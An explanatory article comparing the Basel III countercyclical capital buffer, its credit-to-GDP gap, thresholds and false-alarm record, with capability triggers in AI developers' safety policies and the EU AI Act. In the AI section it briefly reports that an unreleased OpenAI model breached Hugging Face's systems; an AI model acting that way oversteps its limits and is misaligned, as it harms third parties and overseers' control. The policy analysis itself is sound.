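# The countercyclical capital buffer as a precedent for AI policy triggers with advance notice

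## What the countercyclical capital buffer is, and what an AI trigger is

The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that banks must hold when regulators judge that credit risk is building up across the banking system. It normally ranges from 0 to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, the total of its assets after each is scaled by its riskiness. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where bank regulators from the main financial centres agree common standards, introduced the buffer in 2010 as part of Basel III, the package of rules that followed the financial crisis of 2007–09. National regulators give banks up to twelve months' notice before raising the buffer but can cut it immediately.

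An AI trigger is a condition that a developer or government sets in advance. When an AI system meets it, a stated safeguard, restriction or review takes effect. AI companies have written triggers into their safety policies, and lawmakers have begun to write them into statutes, but nobody has operated one for long. Bank regulators have worked with the countercyclical capital buffer for more than a decade, and like an AI trigger, it is meant to take effect before harm occurs.

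### Why banks need capital before a crisis

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that the bank does not have to repay, mainly money from shareholders and profits it has kept. Farag, Harland and Nixon explain in *Bank capital and liquidity* that the bank lends this money out with the rest of its funding rather than setting it aside. A bank must repay its depositors and other lenders in full, so when borrowers default, the shareholders' stake shrinks first. If losses exceed that stake, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent.

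Suppose a bank has £100 billion of loans and £50 billion of cash and government bonds. The loans count in full towards its risk-weighted assets and the cash and bonds don't count, so its risk-weighted assets are £100 billion. The bank has borrowed £140 billion, mostly from depositors, and has £10 billion of capital. Its capital ratio is therefore 10%, above the Basel Committee's 8% minimum for total capital. Then borrowers default on £4 billion of loans.

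| £ billion | Before the loss | After the loss | After the bank shrinks to get back to 8% | After the same loss, with 2.5 more capital at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 100 | 96 | 75 | 96 |
| Cash and government bonds | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Deposits and other borrowing | 140 | 140 | 119 | 137.5 |
| Capital | 10 | 6 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Capital ratio | 10% | 6.25% | 8% | 8.9% |

The loss is 4% of the loans but 40% of the capital, and it leaves the bank below the minimum. The bank can repair the ratio by increasing its capital or by holding fewer or safer assets, as Farag and colleagues explain. The Bank of England's *What is capital?* lists two ways to increase capital, keeping back profits and selling new shares. Both are hard just after a large loss, when there is little profit to keep and investors are wary. So the bank makes fewer new loans as old ones are repaid. Its remaining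 £6 billion of capital will support only £75 billion of loans, which means shedding £21 billion, more than five times the original loss.

This is prudent for one bank, but when most banks do it together, sound firms and households cannot borrow, the recession gets worse and more loans go bad. Coelho and Restoy (2024), in *Capital buffers and the micro-macro nexus*, call this a fallacy of composition, in which each bank acts sensibly but the result is bad for all of them. Britain went through a severe version in 2008. According to the Bank of England, lending "ground to a complete halt", the government had to bail out several banks, a million more people were out of work, and the recession was the deepest for 80 years.

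Regulators drew the lesson that banks should build up capital in good years, when they have profits to retain. The last column of the table shows why. With an extra £2.5 billion at the start, the bank takes the same loss, stays above 8% and has no need to cut lending. This works only if regulators drop the extra demand once the losses arrive. If they went on insisting on 10.5%, the bank would again be short and under pressure to shrink. (The table leaves out the other layers of capital that banks must hold, one of which comes up below.)

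### What the buffer is for

The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (December 2010) sets out the buffer's aim, which is to ensure that banks as a group have enough capital to keep credit flowing when stress follows a period of excessive credit growth. The Committee assigned the separate task of keeping each bank solvent to the minimum requirement and the capital conservation buffer, a fixed layer of 2.5% on top of the minimum.

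A higher capital requirement may also make credit more expensive and so restrain a boom. The Basel Committee called this a "positive side benefit" and ruled out using the buffer to manage the economic cycle or asset prices. *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), the Committee's restatement of the guidance, keeps both points. By this standard, the buffer succeeds if the capital is there when a crisis comes, even if it did not restrain the boom. Not all national authorities share this emphasis. According to Coelho and Restoy, the US Federal Reserve Board also aims to reduce swings in the supply of credit.

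### How the buffer goes up and comes down

The cycle starts with an indicator, the credit-to-GDP gap, which is private credit as a percentage of GDP minus its long-run trend, in percentage points. A formula turns the gap into a buffer guide, a suggested buffer rate based on the gap alone.

Officials must calculate and publish the common guide and address it in their decisions, but they may depart from it if they explain why. This arrangement is called guided discretion. The Basel Committee suggested that officials also look at asset prices, banks' funding costs, surveys of credit conditions, GDP growth and borrowers' ability to repay. It conceded that the guide "does not always work well in all jurisdictions at all times". For instance, the gap can widen because GDP has fallen in a slump, which is a poor time to ask banks for more capital.

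The Basel Committee let each country choose who sets the buffer. In the United Kingdom the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee decides, and in the United States the Federal Reserve Board does. In the European banking union a national authority sets the rate and the European Central Bank can add to it. The Basel Committee thought it sensible for authorities to make decisions at least quarterly, partly because the credit cycle may turn during the notice period that follows.

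If the authority decides to raise the rate, it announces the new rate and the date it takes effect. The notice period, the time between a requirement's announcement and its effective date, can last up to twelve months so that banks can adjust their capital plans. A bank may meet the new rate sooner.

Once the requirement is in force, each bank's rate depends on where it lends. A bank with three quarters of its private lending (measured by the capital the loans require) in a country with a 2% buffer, and the rest in a country with none, must meet a rate of 1.5% on all its risk-weighted assets. This holds wherever the bank has its headquarters. For loans made abroad, a regulator must hold its own banks to at least the host country's rate, though it need not match a host rate above 2.5% and may always require more. Without this minimum, foreign banks could undercut local ones and lend more in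 a country whose authority was worried about lending.

A bank that falls short of the buffer faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses, but it keeps its licence and can go on lending. The Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* gives a scale of limits, which the countercyclical buffer extends to higher capital ratios. The ratios below count common equity (ordinary shares and retained profits), minus any that the bank needs to meet the 8% minimum for total capital.

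| Common equity ratio, buffer at zero | Common equity ratio, buffer at 2.5% | Share of earnings the bank must keep |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 4.5% to 5.75% | 100% |
| 5.125% to 5.75% | 5.75% to 7.0% | 80% |
| 5.75% to 6.375% | 7.0% to 8.25% | 60% |
| 6.375% to 7.0% | 8.25% to 9.5% | 40% |
| Above 7.0% | Above 9.5% | 0% |

A bank at 8% faces no limit on payouts when the buffer is zero. When the buffer is at its usual maximum, the bank must keep 60% of its earnings. To pay out more than the scale allows, it can raise new capital from investors equal to the excess. The Basel Committee kept the penalty mild because it expected banks to draw on their buffers under stress and did not want the top of the range to become a new minimum.

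When a crisis breaks out, or when the risk fades without one, the authority cuts the buffer rate and banks may use the capital at once. The Basel Committee describes the countercyclical buffer as the only one in its framework that authorities can release. It advises them to act promptly in times of stress, because credit growth can lag behind the stress, and to indicate how long they expect the release to last. A bank unsure whether the requirement will return next quarter has reason to hold on to the capital. Supervisors can still stop a bank from distributing the released capital to shareholders if they think that would be imprudent.

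### What an AI trigger looks like

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels in its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI does not deploy it before sufficiently reducing the associated risks. If a model still under development reaches the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

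A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can do either of two things. One is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention. The other is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

This trigger has already fired. In August 2026, OpenAI stated that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that further tests had led the company to place Astra at that level, the first model to be placed there, which required stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after another of its unreleased models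 had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Other developers have similar policies. Anthropic's first dates from September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it as committing the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic has since comprehensively rewritten the policy.

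GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, also notes that such company policies served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a numerical trigger. If a developer uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train a general-purpose model, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", though the developer may argue that its model is an exception. A developer that crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack.

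### Why compare the two

Both kinds of trigger have to take effect before the harm occurs. A bank cannot easily raise capital once its loans have gone bad, and a developer who starts on safeguards after someone has used a model in an attack has started too late. Officials or companies must therefore rely on early measurements that are only proxies for the danger. Credit growth is a proxy for the risk of a banking crisis, while training computation and test results are proxies for what an AI system might do in the world.

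Like bank regulators, people who apply AI triggers rely on imperfect proxies for risk. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but it admitted in the same statement that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and rested on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Those who must comply also need time to prepare. Banks need time to retain profits, and AI developers need time to build and test monitoring and access controls. OpenAI has since proposed, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, that leading developers should show they have adequate safeguards before they cross each further capability threshold. Under such a rule, developers would have to prepare before the trigger fires, whereas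 banks prepare after regulators announce a buffer increase.

The Basel Committee intended the buffer mainly to make the banking system more resilient, and counted slowing the boom as a side benefit. An AI trigger that calls for stronger safeguards is close to the main aim, since the activity continues and society is better able to withstand a failure. A trigger that calls for a pause mainly slows the boom. Evidence that the buffer makes banks more resilient would be weak evidence that it slows booms.

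Bank regulators also have advantages that designers of AI triggers lack. When a credit boom ends, the authority can lower the buffer and start again. An AI capability does not recede once developers know how to produce it, so no downturn signals that the trigger can be lifted. Regulators can test an indicator against a long record of banking crises in many countries, whereas the AI harms that most worry the people who write these triggers have few or no precedents. Central banks can also lend to a bank that runs short of cash in a crisis, which gives it time but does not replace lost capital. No institution can give comparable help to a developer whose safeguards have failed.

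## How the credit-to-GDP gap is computed and turned into a buffer rate

In an annex to its 2010 guidance, the Basel Committee described how to calculate the gap and the buffer guide in enough detail that anyone with quarterly credit and GDP figures can do it in a spreadsheet.

### The ratio of credit to GDP

The authority divides private credit by a year's GDP, both in current prices, and multiplies by 100. In the first quarter of 2006, British private credit was £1,708 billion and GDP was £1,271 billion, so the ratio was 134.3%.

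Credit here means everything that households and non-financial firms have borrowed, whether from domestic banks, foreign banks, other lenders or bondholders. The Basel Committee chose this broad measure for three reasons. Banks can suffer from a credit boom that other lenders financed. A narrow measure would tempt banks to move lending to firms it didn't cover. In the Committee's tests, broad credit also predicted banking stress considerably better than narrow credit did. The Committee excluded lending between financial firms, as well as government debt, which tends to fall in good times and rise in bad ones and so obscures the credit cycle.

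Few countries had data this complete in 2010. The Committee's own British series counts only sterling lending by banks and building societies.

### The trend and the gap

In many countries, credit has grown faster than GDP for decades as financial systems developed, so a high credit-to-GDP ratio is not in itself a warning. The Basel Committee therefore compares each country's ratio with its own long-run trend, which it estimates with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard tool in macroeconomics.

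Write y<sub>s</sub> for the ratio in quarter s and τ<sub>s</sub> for the trend in that quarter. Given data from quarter 1 to quarter t, the filter finds the trend values that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ<sub>s=1…t</sub> (y<sub>s</sub> − τ<sub>s</sub>)² + λ Σ<sub>s=2…t−1</sub> [(τ<sub>s+1</sub> − τ<sub>s</sub>) − (τ<sub>s</sub> − τ<sub>s−1</sub>)]²

The part before the plus sign grows as the trend moves away from the data. The part after it grows as the trend bends, because the square brackets contain the change in the trend's slope from one quarter to the next. The smoothing parameter λ (lambda) sets how heavily bending is penalized. If λ is zero, the trend matches the data exactly, and as λ becomes very large, the trend approaches a straight line.

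The Basel Committee set λ at 400,000. At that value, changing the trend's slope by 0.01 points adds the same penalty as leaving the trend 6.3 points away from the ratio for a quarter. At 1,600, the usual value for studying business cycles in quarterly data, the same change in slope adds the same penalty as a distance of 0.4 points.

λ is larger because credit cycles are longer than business cycles. In *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011) found that crises in their sample came every 20 to 25 years on average, and assumed that the financial cycle is four times as long as the business cycle. A published rule for adapting the filter multiplies λ by the fourth power of that ratio, which gives 1,600 × 4⁴ = 409,600, or roughly 400,000.

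The filter is also one-sided. To get the trend for the first quarter of 2006, the authority runs it on data up to that quarter and keeps only the last value. For the next quarter it adds one observation and runs the whole calculation again. The published trend is therefore a chain of end points from separate runs, and no value in it depends on later events. (Statistical offices do revise past credit and GDP figures, so a trend calculated today for 2006 can still differ from the one that officials would have seen at the time.)

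For Britain in the first quarter of 2006 the trend was 128.1%, which left a gap of 6.2 points.

### The buffer guide

The guide is zero when the gap is 2 points or less, and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets when the gap is 10 points or more. In between it rises in a straight line:

buffer guide = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8

Each extra point of gap adds about 0.31 percentage points to the guide, so a gap of 6 gives 1.25%. The Basel Committee published the British series for 1999 to 2009 as an illustration. Applying the formula to six quarters of that series gives these rates.

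| Quarter | Credit-to-GDP ratio (%) | Trend (%) | Gap (points) | Buffer guide (% of risk-weighted assets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q2 | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| 2005 Q4 | 131.9 | 127.0 | 4.9 | 0.91 |
| 2006 Q1 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31 |
| 2006 Q2 | 139.1 | 129.4 | 9.7 | 2.41 |
| 2006 Q3 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.50 |

The Committee dates the start of the British crisis to the third quarter of 2007. The guide rose above zero three years earlier and reached its maximum one year before the crisis, so with twelve months' notice the last increase would have taken effect just as the crisis began.

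The guide rose unevenly. It took more than a year to go from 0.25% to 0.91%, then rose by 1.1 percentage points in the second quarter of 2006 alone, when credit grew by 4.7% and GDP by 1.1%. A quarter after reaching 10.0 percentage points, the gap fell to 9.0, which would have lowered the guide to 2.19% before it rose again.

The British figures also show that a one-sided trend rises during a long boom, which limits how much the gap widens. Between the second quarter of 2004 and the third quarter of 2007, the ratio rose by 27.6 points and the trend by 14.5, so the gap widened by only about half as much as the ratio rose. From early 1999 to the end of 2003, the ratio rose by more than 17 points while the gap stayed below zero. The trend had started that period well above the ratio, probably because it still reflected the boom of the late 1980s, when the gap reached about 19 points.

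The British gap also widened in the slump, reaching 23.8 points in the first quarter of 2009 as credit kept growing and GDP fell. This kept the guide at 2.5%. Drehmann and colleagues found no indicator that could reliably time the buffer's release. Market measures such as credit spreads moved at the right moment but often moved at other times too. The Basel Committee therefore left the release to officials' judgement.

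### Why the gap and not something else

The Basel Committee drew on research by economists at the Bank for International Settlements. Drehmann and colleagues published a fuller version of the comparison, using data on 36 countries, going back to 1960 where possible, and a list of 49 banking crises. They tried a range of thresholds for each indicator. A signal counted as correct if a crisis followed within three years, and as a false alarm if none did. They ignored the two years after each crisis began, since a crisis that has already started doesn't need predicting.

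They then divided the false-alarm rate by the share of crises predicted to get a noise-to-signal ratio, where lower is better. Minimising that ratio alone would favour indicators that rarely signal a crisis, so they considered only thresholds that predicted at least two thirds of the crises. The table gives each indicator's best result under that condition.

| Indicator | Crises in the test | Threshold | Crises predicted | False-alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
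|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 36 | above 10 points | 67% | 11% | 16% |
| Credit growth minus GDP growth | 39 | above 8 points | 69% | 16% | 23% |
| Property price growth | 25 | above 7% | 68% | 20% | 30% |
| Credit growth | 45 | above 12% | 67% | 22% | 33% |
| Share price growth | 28 | above 21% | 86% | 30% | 34% |
| GDP growth | 40 | above 3.5% | 90% | 54% | 60% |
| Bank losses | 28 | below 0.5% of assets | 89% | 63% | 71% |
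| Bank profits | 28 | above 0.7% of assets | 71% | 57% | 79% |
| Corporate bond spreads | 4 | below 1.3 points | 75% | 59% | 79% |

Because the samples differ, Drehmann and colleagues repeated the exercise on 18 crises for which they had all the macroeconomic and banking series. Money supply growth did almost as well as the gap on these crises, with a ratio of 16% against 15%, but its ratio was above 50% on the full set, where the gap still did well.

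Anyone choosing an indicator will learn more from why the others failed than from the rankings. Credit growth picks up the same booms as the gap, but it varies sharply from quarter to quarter. The gap compares levels, so it moves smoothly and allows for a long-run rise in borrowing.

Property and share prices rise strongly before crises, but they tend to fall back well before the crisis begins. An authority that tied the buffer to them would have started to release it too early.

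Bank profits gave a good signal in Britain and the United States before 2007 and in Spain in the early 1990s, but a poor one in other cases. In the United States in the early 1990s, for example, total profits kept rising through a period of banking stress. Bank losses are low in every good year, so they cannot distinguish an ordinary expansion from a reckless one, and a rule based on them would have required a very large buffer early in each upswing.

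Corporate bond spreads, the extra interest that companies pay over governments, looked like an excellent indicator in the 2007 crisis because they fell below average beforehand and rose sharply as soon as strains appeared. But the data covered more than one cycle only for the United States, where a buffer based on spreads would have been larger before the 2001 recession, which brought no banking crisis, than before 2007.

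GDP growth did badly as a guide for the buffer because business cycles are shorter than financial cycles. Inflation-adjusted credit kept growing in more than half of the recessions that Drehmann and colleagues studied. They added that GDP growth would be the natural guide if regulators wanted the buffer to smooth the economy rather than protect banks.

### How the Basel Committee set the two thresholds

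The Basel Committee wanted the lower threshold to be low enough for banks to build up capital gradually before a crisis, but high enough for the guide to stay at zero in normal times. Banks have a year to comply with an increase, so the Committee reasoned that the gap should cross the lower threshold at least two to three years before a crisis. The upper threshold had to be low enough for the buffer to reach its maximum before a major crisis.

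The Committee then looked at the gap in the five years before each of 24 crises, nine of which it classed as very severe. These are four of the nine.

| Crisis | Average gap in the third year before | Second year before | Last year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2007 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| United States, 2007 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| Japan, 1992 | 11.8 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| Ireland, 2008 | 37.6 | 41.9 | 53.2 |

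Britain had the smallest gap of the nine in the third year before its crisis, and the smallest pre-crisis peak, 10.9. With a lower threshold of 3, Britain would not have met the timing condition comfortably, and with an upper threshold of 11, its buffer guide would not have reached 2.5%. The Committee did not say it chose 2 and 10 to fit the British boom, but the boom only narrowly fits both. The thresholds' success on these nine crises is therefore weak evidence that they will work on later ones, which need a separate test.

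Japan met the conditions, but the buffer would have helped its banks little. Its gap passed 10 percentage points several years before the crisis and then shrank, so the average gap in the last year before the crisis implies a buffer guide of only 0.14%.

The Committee also ran a statistical exercise and reported that thresholds of 2 and 10 struck a robust balance between missed crises and false alarms. It found no relationship between the right thresholds and a country's stage of development, so it adopted the same numbers everywhere. The Committee acknowledged that uniform thresholds let credit run further above trend, in percentage terms, in countries with low trend ratios. Credit can run 4% above trend before the buffer guide rises above zero in a country whose trend ratio is 50%, but only 1% where the ratio is 200%.

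### The dispute over the filter

James Hamilton, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, objects to the filter itself in *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter* (2017). He notes that many economic series behave roughly like random walks, in which past changes don't help predict the next one. When the filter is applied to such a series, it creates smooth cycles that look predictable but aren't in the data.

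His example is the American stock market in the 2000s. A trend fitted to the whole period makes the rises and falls look like temporary swings around a steady path. When he recalculated the trend at each date using only the data available by then, the same movements looked permanent, and nobody could have used it to foresee the fall that began in 2007. He also estimated λ from the data, under the assumptions that would make the filter optimal, and got values near 1 rather than 1,600.

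Hamilton's alternative is to predict a variable some years ahead from its four most recent values, using a regression, and to treat the prediction error as the cyclical part. For credit, he suggested predicting five years ahead.

Drehmann and Yetman (2018), in *Why you should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, accepted these criticisms in principle. But they argued that no theory defines excessive credit, so any gap is only an indicator, and regulators should use whichever one predicts crises best. They compared six versions on 42 economies and 34 crises. Each version started with either the credit-to-GDP ratio or inflation-adjusted credit per person, and then took its deviation from the one-sided trend, its growth over five years, or the error from Hamilton's regression.

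Using population avoids the problem of a ratio that rises when GDP falls, which the economists Repullo and Saurina had also criticised.

Drehmann and Yetman scored each version by the probability that it is higher in a quarter before a crisis than in a quiet quarter. An indicator no better than chance scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Between one and twelve quarters ahead, the Basel gap scored 0.69 to 0.76 and five-year growth in the credit-to-GDP ratio scored 0.69 to 0.74, which was not a statistically significant difference. Hamilton's regression on the same ratio scored only 0.61 to 0.64. It generally did best when Drehmann and Yetman estimated it on the full sample, but that uses later data that a regulator would not yet have.

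Hamilton and Leff (2020) repeated the test in *Measuring the Credit Gap* and attributed the regression's poor performance to too little data. The first American regression estimated five coefficients from 18 observations, and Hamilton and Leff would want about 40 years of data before trusting such estimates.

They also offered an explanation for the filter's good performance. With λ at 400,000 and series of this length, the filter's trend is almost a straight line, and a straight line fitted in the same real-time way predicted crises slightly better than the filter did. But a straight line describes the data badly. In 34 of the 42 countries, a standard test rejected the hypothesis that the credit ratio fluctuates around a straight-line trend.

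Their other objection is that earlier researchers recommended this gap partly because it had tracked past crises, so a test that includes many of the same crises is not independent. This is the more serious objection for anyone relying on the gap's record, and it also applies to the thresholds.

Drehmann and Yetman (2021), in *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?*, later estimated Hamilton's regression with the same coefficients for every country. Estimated this way, it slightly outperformed the Basel gap, with about one fewer wrong call in ten years. Moura (2022), in a comment on *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, found that the regression shares the filter's main faults, since it too creates patterns of its own and depends on an arbitrary choice, in its case how far ahead to predict. Researchers continue to propose better filters, including a restricted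 version in *Measuring Credit Gaps* (2026), a working document from the Eurasian Fund for Stabilization and Development.

Hamilton and Leff's preferred simple measure is five-year growth in the ratio, which needs no trend or λ. On average it predicts crises about as well as the gap, but the two can differ widely in a given country. In the first quarter of 2004, the British ratio had grown by 18% in five years, while the gap was 0.3 points. By the third quarter of 2006, five-year growth was 24% and the gap was 10 points. A regulator watching five-year growth would have seen rapid credit expansion at both dates, whereas the buffer guide rose from zero to its maximum.

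## How often the gap gave false alarms or missed crises

How often the gap gives false alarms or misses crises depends on the threshold and on how long an authority waits for a crisis before calling an alarm false.

In the comparison above, Drehmann and colleagues found that a gap above 10 points came before 67% of crises, with a false-alarm rate of 11%. Because crises are rare, even that rate produces many false signals. A country with a crisis every 22 or 23 years, about the average in their sample, would have three years before each crisis, two just after it, and 17 or 18 quiet years. If the gap stood above 10 in 67% of the pre-crisis years and 11% of the quiet ones, each cycle would bring about two years of correct signals and nearly two years of false ones. So for about half the time that the buffer guide stood at its maximum, no crisis would be on the way. The real share of false signals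 is probably somewhat higher, since a crisis can count as predicted even if the gap was above 10 for only part of the three years.

### The Basel Committee's back-test

The Basel Committee tested its thresholds on 24 crises. Nine were very severe, nine others had domestic causes, and six came mainly from banks' exposures abroad. The following counts are based on the Committee's annual averages of the gap.

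| Type of crisis | Number | Gap above 2 in the third year before | Gap above 2 in the last year before | Gap above 10 in the last year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very severe | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Other domestic | 9 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| From exposures abroad | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 24 | 18 | 19 | 15 |

By this count, the gap passed 2 points as early as the Committee wanted before 18 of the 24 crises. But the Committee already knew about these crises when it chose its thresholds, so the count probably overstates how well the gap warns of crises. Nine of the 24 also began in 2007 or 2008 and were largely one event, so there are fewer than 24 independent tests.

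The gap did worst on the crises that came from abroad.

| Crisis | Average gap in the third year before | Second year before | Last year before | Buffer guide at the last year's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2007 | −7.4 | −7.6 | −11.2 | 0 |
| Switzerland, 2007 | −4.8 | −1.9 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Japan, 2008 | −9.6 | −7.8 | −6.3 | 0 |
| Belgium, 2008 | −2.1 | 4.0 | 10.2 | 2.5% |
| France, 2008 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 11.3 | 2.5% |
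| South Korea, 1997 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 11.0 | 2.5% |

The German, Swiss and Japanese misses are unsurprising because the gap measures how much households and firms inside a country have borrowed, not what its banks bought elsewhere. The buffer rules partly address this, because a bank's rate depends on where it lends. A German bank with American loans would have faced the American rate on them. But if a quarter of its private lending had been in countries with a 2.5% buffer and the rest at home with no buffer, its overall rate would have been only about 0.6%.

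Switzerland's low starting point also mattered. Its gap rose by 15 points, from an average of −14.0 in the fifth year before the crisis to 1.2 in the last year before it. The British gap rose by only 11 points over the equivalent years, from −0.9 to 10.0, but that was enough to take the guide from zero to its maximum. The Swiss guide would have reached only 0.34% in the quarter with the widest gap, 3.1 points.

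The Committee mentions Germany in the late 1990s as a false alarm. The German gap averaged 9.2 points in 1998, 10.6 in 1999 and 10.0 in 2000, so the guide would have been at or near its maximum for three years. In the gap's defence, the Committee notes that German banks came under severe strain soon afterwards, though without a full crisis. By the time a full crisis came in 2007, the guide would have been at zero for years, so an authority following it would have had no buffer.

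Australia is a clearer false alarm, and the Committee doesn't discuss it. According to its table, the Australian gap averaged 10.9 points in 2004, rose to 17.0 in 2007 and was still above 10 in 2008. The guide would have stayed at 2.5% for about five years. The table lists no Australian crisis after the one that began in 1989.

### Real-time estimates against later ones

Because the Committee's trend is one-sided, a regulator in 2001 would have seen roughly the number that the back-test assigns to 2001. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), two economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, examined how reliable that number was in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*. They compared the gap as estimated at the time with the gap as estimated once later data had come in.

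They calculated three versions of the gap from American data. For the real-time estimate, they ran the filter on each of 63 successive editions of the official credit and GDP figures, from 1995 to 2010, and kept the last value each time. For the final estimate, they ran the filter once over the whole series as published at the end of 2010, so the trend in any quarter also drew on later quarters. The third version used the 2010 edition of the data but cut it off at each quarter in turn. If data revisions were the main problem, the first and third versions would differ a lot.

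Data revisions made little difference. Nearly all of the revision to the gap came from the end point of the trend. In the middle of a series, the filter estimates the trend from data on both sides of a quarter, but for the latest quarter it has only past data. If credit then keeps climbing, the later estimate of the trend for that quarter is higher, and the gap shrinks. Because data revisions mattered so little, Edge and Meisenzahl could use the third version for a longer period, 1980 to 2010.

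They repeated the exercise with eleven ways of estimating the trend, including four settings of the Hodrick-Prescott filter, several fitted lines and curves, and band-pass filters, which separate out cycles of a chosen length. To compare the methods, they called a gap excessive when it was in the top tenth of its own history, a cutoff usually several points above the Committee's lower threshold of 2. The table below shows some of their results. Its first two columns of figures are standard deviations, in percentage points.

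| Trend | Size of final gap | Size of revision | Real-time gap had the wrong sign | Real-time "excessive" readings that the final estimate confirmed | Finally "excessive" quarters caught in real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel filter (λ = 400,000) | 6.4 | 4.7 | 27% of quarters | 40% | 91% |
| Same filter, λ = 1,600 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 38% | 15% | 33% |
| Straight line | 9.1 | 2.4 | 11% | 39% | 100% |
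| Cubic curve | 6.3 | 7.0 | 39% | 21% | 30% |
| Band-pass, cycles up to 15 years | 3.2 | 3.1 | 32% | 0% | 0% |

For most methods, the revisions were about as large as the gap itself. The Basel filter did better than most, but its largest downward revision was still 10 points, enough to take the buffer guide from its maximum to zero. For every method, the final estimates confirmed no more than 40% of the readings that had looked excessive at the time. The Basel filter rarely missed a quarter that later looked excessive, so its errors were mostly false alarms. Many of them fell between 2001 and 2003, when several methods indicated a buffer in real time but the final estimates did not.

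The filter's end point may not be the only cause of the 40% figure, though. The final estimate confirmed only 39% of the straight-line trend's excessive readings, even though that trend had small revisions and its real-time and final gaps had a correlation of 0.97. The end point can't be the main reason for that result. A more likely reason is that "excessive" meant the top tenth of readings, and the cut-off for the top tenth moves as the sample grows. The boom and slump of 2004 to 2010 pushed it up, so readings that were high by the standards of 2001 no longer qualified. A fixed threshold, like the Committee's, would have avoided this problem.

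Edge and Meisenzahl also looked at revisions within one year, since banks may have that long to comply. If the estimate swung widely during the notice period, regulators would often be enforcing a requirement that the data no longer supported. With the Basel filter, the one-year revisions were modest. Their standard deviation was 1.4 points, less than a third of that for the eventual revisions. The largest was 2.7 points, which would move the buffer guide by about 0.9 percentage points.

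Revision is slow because the large λ makes the trend so stiff that four more quarters of data barely change it. With λ at 1,600, the trend is more flexible, and nearly two thirds of the eventual revision arrived within the year. Slow revision helps banks, since the requirement they are preparing for is unlikely to be dropped, but it means the authority learns little during the notice period about whether its alarm was false. After one year, 62% of the readings first classed as excessive still looked excessive, and the share later fell to 40%.

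### What acting on false alarms would have cost

To estimate how the errors would have affected banks, Edge and Meisenzahl supposed that American regulators had raised the buffer in the last quarter of 2001 or the second quarter of 2003. Using each bank's actual capital ratio, they added up the extra capital that banks below the new requirement would have needed. Their baseline was 10% of risk-weighted assets, the level at which American regulators count a bank as well capitalized.

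| Requirement | Capital shortfall, 2001 Q4 ($ billion) | Capital shortfall, 2003 Q2 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 11% | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| 11.5% | 12.9 | 15.7 |
| 12% | 24.4 | 28.4 |
| 12%, and banks want a further 0.5% as a cushion | 39.9 | 46.4 |
| 12%, and banks want a further 1% as a cushion | 58.8 | 67.3 |

The higher rows are closer to what the Basel formula would have given. The Committee's series for the United States has an average gap of 7.5 points in 2001 and 8.8 in 2003, which gives buffer guides of 1.7% and 2.1%.

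Edge and Meisenzahl then estimated how much the shortfalls would have reduced lending. Earlier research had found that banks cut loans by $1.86 for each dollar they were short of their own capital target, and by $3.16 for each dollar short of a regulatory requirement. On that basis, a 2-point buffer in late 2001 would have reduced lending by $45 billion to $141 billion, and one in 2003 by $53 billion to $162 billion. The upper figures, which assume that banks also rebuilt a one-point cushion above the requirement, amount to 7.6% less new lending in the first case and 8.9% less in the second.

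The timing would also have been bad, because the last quarter of 2001 was the trough of a recession. Bank lending, adjusted for inflation, was roughly flat over the following year. Edge and Meisenzahl calculated that with the buffer it would have fallen much as it did in the credit crunches after the recessions of 1990–91 and 2007–09. To check whether the gap was high only because GDP had dropped, they replaced GDP with an estimate of the economy's potential output and got much the same results.

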